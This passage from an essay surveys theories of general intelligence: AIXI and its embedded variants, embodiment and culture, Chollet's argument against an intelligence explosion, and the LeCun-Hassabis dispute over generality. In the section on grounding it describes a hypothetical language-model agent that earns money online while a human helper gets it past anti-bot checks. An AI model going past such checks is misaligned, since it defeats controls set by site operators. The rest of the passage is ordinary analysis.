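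In their terms, Υ is an example of Bayesian decision theory, which ranks options by average success under a chosen set of probabilities. Two well-known alternatives need no probabilities. *Maximin* ranks options by their worst result. In the toy table the generalist's worst value is 0.4 and the specialist's is 0.1, so the generalist ranks higher on either machine. *Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available in each environment and ranks options by their largest shortfall. The specialist falls 0.6 short in environment A and the generalist falls 0.6 short in environment C, so they tie.

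Judging agents by their worst result or their largest regret is no use over all computable environments. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst result is zero. For any agent with a fixed first move, another environment gives no reward after that move and the maximum reward after any other, so every such agent has the largest possible regret. Dropping the weights on environments therefore requires a narrower range of environments.

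Dominitz and Manski accept this and suggest that intelligence might lie in the narrowing itself, as a general ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities without ruling out things that could happen or ignoring credible information. They admit that "realistic" is vague too. Their proposal replaces a precise but arbitrary weighting with a judgement about the world for which there is no formula yet.

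### Software and the computer that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, treats Leike and Hutter's theorems as a symptom of a deeper mistake, the idea that software can be intelligent. Software has no behaviour until something runs it. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the hardware or other interpreter that runs it and f₃ the world, then the result is f₃(f₂(f₁)). If a delivery robot were wired so that the signal for "left" turned it right, an excellent route-finding program would get it lost. A claim about f₁ alone therefore leaves out f₂ and f₃, which also affect the result. Bennett calls the mistake *computational dualism*, after Descartes's view that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland.

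This is a fair objection to the idea that a superintelligent program would be superintelligent on any hardware. It has less force against Υ, which scores a rule for choosing actions after each history, whatever produces the choices. The robot with crossed wires follows a different rule and gets a different score. In Leike and Hutter's theorems, the arbitrary machine sets each environment's weight, both in the measure and in AIXI's beliefs. It isn't the hardware that carries out AIXI's decisions, and Bennett presents the comparison between the two as an informal analogy.

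Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. It starts from the possible states of the world and defines a fact as the set of states in which that fact is true. A body or a computer can register only some facts, which form its *vocabulary*. A task consists of situations and the correct ways to complete them, and a policy is a constraint on how to complete them.

A learner should then choose the *weakest* policy that fits its examples, the one compatible with the largest number of complete descriptions. Suppose all of a driver's successful trips avoided the motorway and were made in a red van. "Avoid the motorway" and "avoid the motorway and drive a red van" both fit, but the first allows more possibilities and is more likely to work on other trips.

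The first rule is also shorter, so choosing the simpler rule would have given the same result. But the driver could invent a single word, "redroute", for the second rule, making it as short as the first but no more useful than before. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) proves in general that simplicity depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, then a single fact can express any rule, so all behaviours are equally simple. Weakness concerns what a rule allows rather than how short it is.

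Simple rules tend to generalise in practice, which Bennett attributes to how vocabularies arise. Natural selection and other goal-directed processes favour versatile behaviour, and a finite vocabulary works best if the most widely useful rules have short forms. On this account, simplicity correlates with success but doesn't cause it. In Bennett's earlier experiments, learners that chose weak rules generalised 110% to 500% better than learners that chose simple ones.

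Bennett claims that this approach gives an objective upper limit on intelligence, which an agent would reach with the best vocabulary for its task and the weakest correct policy. The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because nothing in the world favours one goal over another. But equal likelihood is also a weighting, and the set of tasks it applies to depends on the vocabulary. Only the vocabulary of all possible facts would avoid this choice, and Bennett concedes that real systems can't have it. The approach therefore moves the arbitrary choice from the reference machine to the body's vocabulary, which may be easier to study.

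### Agents inside their worlds

AIXI is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that the game isn't simulating the player. AIXI can learn that an action brings no further reward, but it can't consider that something in the world might change the way it makes decisions. Υ also separates the agent from its environment, because it treats the agent as a fixed rule that no environment can alter. Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings, and a blow to the head or a power cut can change how they choose.

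The most direct remedy is to have AIXI predict its own actions and everything else as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*, and they found that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They tested its predictions in about the simplest world possible, where each observation copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match. This happens because it treats its own actions as evidence about the world, so a hypothesis that predicted the actions well gains weight even if it poorly predicts what the world does in response.

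This doesn't yet prove that joint AIXI would behave badly, because the troublesome sequences come from an imaginary adversary, and the agent might never choose such actions itself. A small correction also removes the failure in deterministic worlds. The standard universal prior assigns some probability to the sequence ending. If joint AIXI redistributes this probability among the possible next observations, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether anything similar holds for worlds that involve chance is an open problem.

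Wyeth and Hutter also review more elaborate ways of putting AIXI inside its world:

| Version | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a special oracle about machines like themselves, so it can model agents like itself | Still needs unlimited computation |
| Self-AIXI | Is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans one step ahead | Works only if the set of policies it considers includes an optimal one |
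| Space-time embedding | The agent is nothing but a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the world | Assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence |

They rate reflective AIXI highest because ordinary AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be one of the computable hypotheses it considers. Reflective AIXI belongs to the same class as its hypotheses, and a program can approximate it ever more closely given enough time.

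None of these versions deals with an agent with limited memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start with a world that can carry out any computation and in which every small part follows the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a world, and the world is always larger than the patch. The agent observes and acts through the cells around it, and the world's rule carries out its computation. However large the patch grows, it has a finite number of internal states, so there are always patterns of behaviour that it can't produce.

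Lewandowski and colleagues use the world itself as the reference machine, replacing an arbitrary computer with a fact about where the agent lives. Müller's argument allows this. But complexity then differs from world to world, so it offers no common scale for agents in different worlds. Their worlds are also already divided into cells containing symbols. Anyone applying the idea to the physical world would first have to encode that world, and would face Müller's problem with the box of gas.

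*Interactivity* is the complexity of an agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the agent's past, so it doesn't depend on reward either. If the future would take 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 30 bits given the past, interactivity is 70. An agent that repeats one action for ever scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is both complex and learnable, and the highest possible score provably depends on the agent's capacity.

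Lewandowski and colleagues trained neural networks to maximise an approximation of interactivity while observing only their own actions. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and rescale their inputs, sustained interactivity and did better as they grew. In networks with a standard nonlinear element, interactivity collapsed. The successful networks produced slowly changing waves of action that served no purpose beyond raising the score. Interactivity may therefore indicate a capacity to keep learning, as the researchers suggest, but an agent could score highly on it without ever achieving a goal.

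## Can intelligence be separated from body, surroundings and culture?

Universal intelligence averages an agent's success over many environments, assuming that the agent stays the same while the environment changes. People who hold the situated view doubt that anything worth calling intelligence would stay the same. In the strongest version of their argument, an ability that seems to be inside the head is a fit between a brain, the body it controls and the places where that body lives. For people, the fit also includes tools and knowledge left by others. If anything other than the brain changes, the ability may disappear.

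### Ticks, ants and robots

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, meaning environment, for the world as a particular animal perceives and affects it. A tick responds to butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and ignores almost everything else around it. Uexküll (1934) argued in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* that animals do not all live in the same world. If he was right, an intelligence test that makes sense to people may tell us very little about a tick.

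However, some animals can extend their Umwelt much further than others. Uexküll listed telescopes, microphones and radios as tools that people use for perceiving. People can't see the butyric acid that ticks respond to, but they identified it through chemistry. Ticks have no similar way to learn about things they can't sense.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, moved the emphasis from perception to behaviour. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a slope at an angle, goes round a pebble and leaves a path so irregular that it is hard to describe. The path is complex because the beach is, and the ant needs only a rough sense of where home is and a few simple ways of getting past obstacles. Simon thinks people's behaviour is also complicated mainly because their environment is. However, he limits this claim to thinking and counts a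 person's memories as part of the environment. Including memories is a large concession, because it puts almost everything an educated adult knows outside the thinker.

Simon also compared mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. As Gigerenzer (2021) explains in *Embodied Heuristics*, nobody can find out why scissors cut so well by examining only one blade. A toolmaker can still test one blade against many others to find out whether it is sharp, and Simon's approach allowed for this kind of comparison. *Models of Environment* (2016) points out that he treated the mind's inner structure as constant across many environments, so it helps to explain behaviour in all of them, just as the ant's few rules help to explain its path on any beach.

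The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied similar ideas to robots. Earlier AI programs had represented the world in symbols. According to *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026), such a program might store the fact that one brick was on another and use logic to plan its next move. This worked for bricks on a table, but common sense seemed to require too many facts to store. Brooks connected his robots' sensors directly to their behaviours and let them "use the world as its own model". A robot that turns whenever it senses a wall doesn't need a map of the room. Many roboticists still share his outlook. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that intelligent behaviour comes from a continuous loop of perceiving, thinking and acting, and that embodied intelligence takes more than installing a large AI model on a robot.

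### Simple rules in the right place

Gigerenzer, a psychologist, studies *ecological rationality*, which is how well a rule of thumb achieves a goal in a given environment. One of his examples is a three-millimetre ant, *Leptothorax albipennis*, that needs to know whether a crack in a rock is big enough for its colony. A scout wanders inside for up to two minutes, leaving a scent trail. It goes out, comes back, wanders again and counts how often it crosses the trail, which happens more often in a smaller space.

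The mathematics comes from an eighteenth-century problem about a needle dropped on floorboards. A needle of length l, dropped on boards of a greater width t, lands across a crack with probability 2l/πt. If each of the ant's walks has length L and the floor has area A, the lines of the trail are on average about A/L apart, so the expected number of crossings is about 2L²/πA. With walks of 50 centimetres, the ant should make about 80 crossings on a floor of 20 square centimetres and 159 on a floor half that size. Researchers found that real ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often when a site was half the required size, close to the predicted factor of two.

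An animal can use this rule only if it can walk around, leave a scent and recognise it. Other rules work in different kinds of bodies. A baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Gigerenzer reports that animals use versions of this *gaze heuristic* to catch prey, by sight or echolocation, and that engineers have built it into rockets.

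How well a rule works may also depend on its surroundings, even if using it doesn't require a body. Suppose someone wants to invest in 50 assets. The simplest rule, 1/N, splits the money equally. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model instead looks for the best balance between expected return and risk. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* (Volz and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes a comparison in which 1/N consistently did better than the mean-variance model on new data. Twelve other optimising models couldn't consistently beat 1/N either.

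The optimiser loses because it has more to estimate. For 50 assets, it needs each asset's average return, how much each return varies, and how the returns in each of the 1,225 pairs move together. That makes 1,325 estimates, all with some error, while 1/N requires none. The simple rule therefore tends to win when returns are hard to predict, there are many assets and there is little past data. With enough data the optimiser wins, but for 50 assets that would take about 500 years of stock prices.

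Rules of thumb that succeed in particular settings may be special cases of one general method, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence is just a collection of tricks that each work in one place. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that two such rules are each equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. The rules are *tallying*, which counts the reasons for each option without weighing them, and *take-the-best*, which decides by the single most reliable reason that separates the options. Weakening the prior gives a range of methods that ends with ordinary regression, which makes full use of the data. Methods in the middle of the range did better than either extreme. A learner that could adjust the strength of its prior could therefore use the rules of thumb, ordinary regression or the methods in between.

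Someone also has to choose among the rules. Volz and Gigerenzer define intelligence as how well a person knows which rule to use in which situation. This ability extends across situations, and people can have more or less of it, so their own definition allows for a kind of general intelligence.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet's 2017 essay combined these ideas into an argument against general intelligence. As MIRI's reply quotes him, he wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in "the problem of being an octopus", and human intelligence in the problem of being human. He imagined putting a newborn human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head.

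In reply to the general claim, Yudkowsky argues that people solve a far broader problem than octopuses do, since people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. He returns to coin tosses to discuss whether a human brain could adapt to an octopus body. The part of the brain that controls movement may be like the rule that always gives heads a 73% chance, in which case it could never adapt. But it may be more like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73% but changes with each toss. With a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would typically fall to 13% after a thousand tosses and below 8% after ten thousand. Yudkowsky considers it an open empirical question which description is right, but he doesn't think much depends on the answer. People learn to drive cars and fly planes, although their ancestors did neither, and he expects they could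 learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console.

Cars and planes are not quite a fair comparison, because engineers designed their controls for human hands and feet. Chollet's newborn has no such controls and no adult knowledge. But human intelligence can also design the controls. Chollet may be right about the newborn brain, and people may still be able to work around their bodies' limits in a way that octopuses can't.

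Chollet restated his position in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*, saying that intelligence is not a property of the brain alone in the way that height is a property of a building. He said Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Without the problem, Chollet said, there is only "potential intelligence". But this potential is close to what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure, which is what an agent would achieve if it met various problems. A clerk who could have discovered relativity differs from one who couldn't, even if neither gets the chance. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether to call the potential or the achievement "intelligence".

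### Meaning without a body

Whether intelligence needs a body at all is a separate issue from whether it needs a particular one. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence needs grounding, which a body can provide, but doesn't need a body itself. They define *embodiment* as being present in physical space, and *grounding* as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by connecting them to things outside the symbols. Someone who has only a dictionary of an unknown language lacks grounding, because it defines each word using other words they don't understand.

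They compared five published definitions of intelligence and concluded that an agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. In their view, all of these require grounding except prediction, since language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns. To have motivation, an agent needs something that makes some states better than others. To tell causes from coincidences, it has to act and observe the results, and to learn from experience, it has to know which results were good. But a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this, as it does for programs that learn chess or Go.

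Their main example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, looks for programming work and does more of whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money for it and gets it past checks designed to keep bots out, but all the ideas have to come from the model. AI agents of this general kind now exist. The example is good evidence that an agent can pursue a complicated goal without a body of its own, but not that intelligence can do without a society, because the model still depends on people for its language, customers and help.

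Samples can capture a continuous signal without loss if they are taken at more than twice its highest frequency. For sound up to 20,000 cycles a second, roughly the limit of human hearing, this means just over 40,000 samples a second. Ma and Narayanan use this result to answer critics who may object that digital symbols carry too little information to replace the physical world. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire an intuitive grasp of physical objects. They also expect AI to become intelligent with a body before it does so without one, because realistic digital environments are hard to build. They may be conceding too much on this second point, since the most capable AI systems so far have been language models that learned without a body.

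*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, hypothesising that general intelligence requires embodiment. It points out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. But those agents also all grew from living cells, and few people would conclude that intelligence requires cells. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems that sense and act on an environment as embodied, so a digital agent in a realistic simulation could qualify under their definition but not under Ma and Narayanan's.

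Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, rejects the term "embodied intelligence" because it excludes nothing, since every thought and computation happens in something physical and the brain is part of the body. Ma and Narayanan answer this kind of objection by saying that a program computes the same thing whichever machine runs it, an idea Bennett would call computational dualism. *LLMs and the ZPD* avoids the problem by tying meaning to the relationship between an agent and its environment, whether or not the agent has a body in the usual sense.

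The evidence supports a modest version of the embodied view. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), several lines of research indicate that human concepts are rooted in bodily experience, but the claim that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence goes beyond the evidence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) sensibly argues that we have to consider the body to understand human intelligence, but that a general notion of intelligence should leave room for agents with other bodies or none.

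### Children, apes and explorers

Chollet thinks culture matters at least as much as the body. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language when they return to society. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and probably only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words. He concluded that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers and other people.

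Yudkowsky replies with a comparison to eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light, but this doesn't mean that light contains the ability to see. There was no selection pressure for vision that could develop in the dark, because children always grew up with light. They also grew up around other people, so the brain may need company to develop even if most of its abilities don't come from other people. An engineer might still be able to design a mind that develops without company, even if evolution never produced one. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much the brain contributes. Cases of feral children can't settle this either, because they are few, the children had usually suffered severe neglect, and some may have been disabled before they were abandoned.

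A better test is to give different brains similar surroundings. Around 1950, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. Chimpanzees are badly equipped for speech, but those that learned signs instead never came close to a child's command of language. Human culture therefore doesn't produce human intelligence in every kind of brain.

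*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were physical, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution someone had just demonstrated. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tests right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape scored between 33% and 36%.

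The researchers concluded that young children have a special talent for learning from other people, not simply more general intelligence than apes. This talent later gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge. A weakness of the study is that humans ran the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children were also far from fully developed, and an adult would do much better than a chimpanzee on the physical tests too. The study is therefore better evidence of how the difference between people and apes begins than of how large it becomes. A talent for learning from others may have begun as a specialised ability, but people can use it to learn almost any subject.

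Adults also depend on what they have learned from others, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich shows with stories of stranded explorers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In the 1840s, ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, though Inuit in the region had long known how to hunt seals and build snow houses. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour, but didn't know how to prepare it safely, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

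The explorers had normal human brains and years of education, but they still couldn't work out in time what the local people knew. Hunger would have made this harder, and more than a hundred newcomers might have struggled to feed themselves in the Arctic whatever they knew. But Henrich also describes how Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island in the early twentieth century, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and did well there. His success depended on Inuit culture as well as on a human brain that could acquire it so quickly.

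Chollet also argues that civilisation as a whole solves problems that no individual could. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves in an online forum. He infers that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech is a slow way to connect brains. This is only one game, and Kasparov had himself learned from generations of chess players, but it does show that adding people doesn't always produce a better problem-solver.

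### The inference to "no intelligence explosion"

Chollet was mainly arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. He said that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

If intelligence does depend on body, surroundings and culture, an AI needs suitable surroundings, but these may still be easy to get and quick to improve. Yudkowsky argues that showing an agent needs some experience doesn't show that it needs a lot. Learning to use a new body might take three days instead of thirty years. An AI would also start with the books, computers and scientific knowledge that civilisation has produced. Chollet therefore needs the further premise that the surroundings can't improve fast enough to keep up with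 the AI.

He believes this partly because people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, or even solve most of the big problems in science. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who replied to the essay on his blog, agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone had a great influence on history. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn little about AI from comparing people, because human brains are so alike. If a new mental ability required ten genes and half the population had each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection could then rarely favour the combination, so any complicated ability must be nearly universal. Einstein's brain was a variation on the usual design and was not a hundred times larger than other people's, but an AI could differ from us much more than he did.

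Chollet also claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. If they kept working in the same way, they would need to be spending about 98% of their time thinking now and 2% waiting for computers. If they spent half their time waiting, even infinitely fast brains would only double the pace. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting. But Chollet's claim is true only if thinking takes up very little of researchers' time, and he gives no measurements showing this.

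Chollet's best evidence is the history of science. Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he said in the interview that scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially. He cited a survey by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries, and the ratings showed no upward trend over time. He attributed this to friction: easy discoveries come first, later researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and larger groups spend more time communicating.

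Barak disagrees about the pace and says science has been accelerating because it keeps improving its own tools. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and notes that the world economy has grown exponentially. These claims are partly about different things, since experts' ratings of scientific importance could stay level while the economy grows. Evidence about one therefore doesn't refute a claim about the other.

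A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose that each improvement in AI doubles the speed of AI research, that the first improvement takes 12 months, and that each one requires more work than the one before:

| Work for each improvement, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four improvements |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
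| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the first case the improvements come faster and faster, and the model would fit infinitely many of them into 48 months, so a shortage of energy or computer chips would eventually have to stop the process. In the second case they arrive at a steady rate, so the number of improvements grows linearly, but the speed of research still doubles every year. In the third case the process slows down. We can't tell from the situated view which case is right. If AI research needs slow experiments or new factories, each step will take more work, which is a good reason to take the surroundings seriously, but researchers have to measure how much more.

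The fact that civilisations solve problems that individuals can't doesn't help Chollet's case either, because a large number of AI systems could work together and share their results, much as scientists do. Barak thinks that simulating average people in larger numbers and at higher speed would accelerate science. The blog post *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* notes that Chollet's argument rules out only a single superintelligent agent that appears out of nowhere, and that a collective system could also turn out to be harmful.

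Chollet's essay is titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but he claimed less in the interview. He accepted that self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving. He expected bottlenecks to prevent an explosion, but described this as an intuition, not a proof.

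## How general is human intelligence?

A person might be able to learn only a narrow range of things, even with a healthy body, helpful neighbours and a good library. Yann LeCun has argued this for years. In a talk at Columbia University, he said that he hates the term AGI because "Humans are highly specialized" (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*). He still thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, which he doesn't consider general.

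### Walking, chess and echoes

Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the belief that human intelligence is general to two ideas. One is that an average educated adult can already do many kinds of tasks, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any task they choose, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both ideas circular because each defines generality by what people can do and then concludes that people are general.

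Goldfeder and colleagues cite *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, as part of their evidence. People find walking easy and chess hard, but chess is easier than walking for computers. They explain this by natural selection, which made people very good at whatever was critical for survival. According to The Decoder, LeCun drew the same contrast in December 2025, saying that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

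Moravec's paradox is good evidence that people have specialised equipment for seeing and moving, and that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. It doesn't show that this equipment is all they have, since people also learn chess, which was never important for survival.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people don't learn chess well. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun attributes this to people's lack of the memory and speed needed to search the tree of possible moves.

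This comparison concerns how well people do things, not how many kinds of things they can do. Machines are also an odd standard, because if engineers built a better machine for every task that people do, people would count as bad at everything even though their abilities hadn't changed. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that playing chess well is computationally easy whether or not anyone has built the machine, but that reply is still about how well people play.

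Echolocation is a better example because people barely have the ability. Some blind people learn to detect objects by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, but bats echolocate far better.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". The strength of this claim depends on how wide that range is. If it covers only tasks like finding food, making simple tools and dealing with other people, calculus and eye surgery are counterexamples. If it also covers calculus and eye surgery, because they reuse old abilities for planning and handling objects, the range is very wide, and most defenders of general intelligence could accept the conclusion.

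### Problems that people can't imagine

LeCun also argues that people feel general only because they can't see what they are missing. In an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he imagines cutting someone's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive as much information as before. But its visual area is set up for neighbouring fibres to carry signals from neighbouring points in the scene, and its cells connect mainly to nearby cells. LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation happened in infancy.

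His prediction is plausible, and if it is right, human vision has a strong built-in assumption about the world, much like a convolutional network's. But a computer program could cope with the scrambling. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so given enough images, the program could work out which fibres belong next to each other. People can write such a program, so the limitation lies in the visual system, and the rest of the mind can sometimes compensate for it.

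LeCun's other example is a container of gas. Physicists describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which hold a tiny fraction of the information in the position and momentum of every molecule. They call the missing information entropy. LeCun suggests that the molecules may be moving in some highly structured way that people aren't wired to perceive.

That is possible, but the example gives no reason to believe it. It also shows that people can think about things they cannot perceive, since physicists discovered gas molecules, which nobody can see unaided. People can also think about things they cannot picture, such as a four-dimensional cube. Anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can extend it to find the cube's diagonal, which is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2 metres, if each side is 1 metre long.

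### Counting the possible functions

In the same interview LeCun offers what he calls a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that people are specialised. He supposes that each fibre of the optic nerve is either on or off, so that the brain receives a string of bits. A rule for recognising a pattern is then a function that assigns yes or no to each possible string. With n bits there are 2^n possible strings, and each could get either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions.

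| Bits | Possible strings | Possible yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

LeCun says in the interview that a million fibres allow "two to the one million" functions. This was a slip, because 2^1,000,000 is the number of binary strings the fibres can carry. The number of functions is far larger, which strengthens his argument.

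A brain can represent almost none of the possible yes-or-no functions of the signals from a million nerve fibres. A device that stores S bits has 2^S possible states, so it can represent at most 2^S different functions. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections between its cells and stores 10 bits in each, or 10^15 bits altogether. There are 2^(2^50) yes-or-no functions of 50 bits, and 10^15 is less than 2^50, so the brain couldn't represent them all. For example, it couldn't represent every way of sorting the patterns on a 5-by-10 grid of black and white squares into two groups. With a million fibres, the share of functions it could represent is practically zero.

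The calculation is sound, but it applies to every physical system. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could not represent most functions of 266 bits. People, ticks and Deep Blue can all represent almost none of the functions of a million bits, so the argument can't show that people are more like Deep Blue than defenders of general intelligence already think.

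LeCun's argument also counts all functions equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. He is right that "general" can't mean "able to compute any function", but this doesn't establish how many patterned functions people can learn.

### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence, and based his own notion of generality on the *Turing machine*. Alan Turing described this imaginary device in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines can run any program if they have enough time, and anything else that can do so is *Turing-complete*. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as calling human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". Goldfeder and colleagues also attribute this argument to Elon Musk, but Musk's post said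 only "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Hassabis has a point, because a patient person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand, and a cat can't. But very simple systems are Turing-complete too, including Conway's Game of Life, which only recolours squares by a fixed rule. The computer that ran Deep Blue's chess program could also have run other programs. If being able to run any program made something general, the Game of Life would be as general as a person. It can run a learning program that someone has encoded in its squares, but it has no tendency to learn by itself.

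A Turing-complete system could in principle find whatever program it needs by trying them all, but this would take far too long. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. So saying that a system could learn something "given enough time" may not distinguish a good learner from a hopeless one.

According to Benzinga's summary, LeCun replied by conceding that the brain is Turing-complete in theory but arguing that it is highly inefficient at most computational problems. He also called the disagreement largely semantic, since he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues conceded less, calling even approximate Turing-completeness "far from an obvious fact". They also say that the question misses the point, because real people have finite memory, time and attention.

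LeCun has the stronger argument about Turing machines, but Hassabis also made a point that doesn't depend on them. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They did so with finite memory and limited time, so the objection about efficiency doesn't apply. But these inventions took many people many generations, so they are better evidence of what humanity can do than of what any one brain can do.

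### Cards and cheaters

Psychologists have tried to find out whether the mind relies on general abilities or specialised ones. Some evolutionary psychologists think it consists largely of *modules*, mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems. *Reason and less* describes the strongest version of this view, *massive modularity*, in which the mind has thousands of modules for tasks such as choosing mates and detecting cheaters.

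In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) review 25 years of their own work on a suspected module for social exchange, which means giving someone a benefit on condition that they give something back. They chose social exchange partly because it should be easy for a powerful general intelligence, since it is much simpler than language or vision and benefits both sides. If people have special machinery even for this, whatever general mechanisms they have are probably weak. Cosmides and Tooby also wanted to study reasoning, because most researchers regard it as the clearest case of an ability that works the same way on any subject.

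Their main tool was the *Wason selection task*, a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) had already used it to test the idea. People see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds. In an abstract version, the cards have letters on one side and numbers on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A always has a 4 on its other side. In a social version, each card shows a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18.

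| Abstract card | Social card | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes, the other side could break the rule |
| T | Cola | No, the rule doesn't apply |
| 4 | 25 years old | No, nothing on the other side could break the rule |
| 7 | 16 years old | Yes, the other side could break the rule |

The two versions have the same logical form, but people find the social one much easier. In the abstract version, most people correctly pick the A, but many also pick the 4 and overlook the 7. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* puts the usual success rate for abstract versions at around 10%. *Reason and less* reports success rates of about 6% with arbitrary rules and about 80% with rules like the one about beer.

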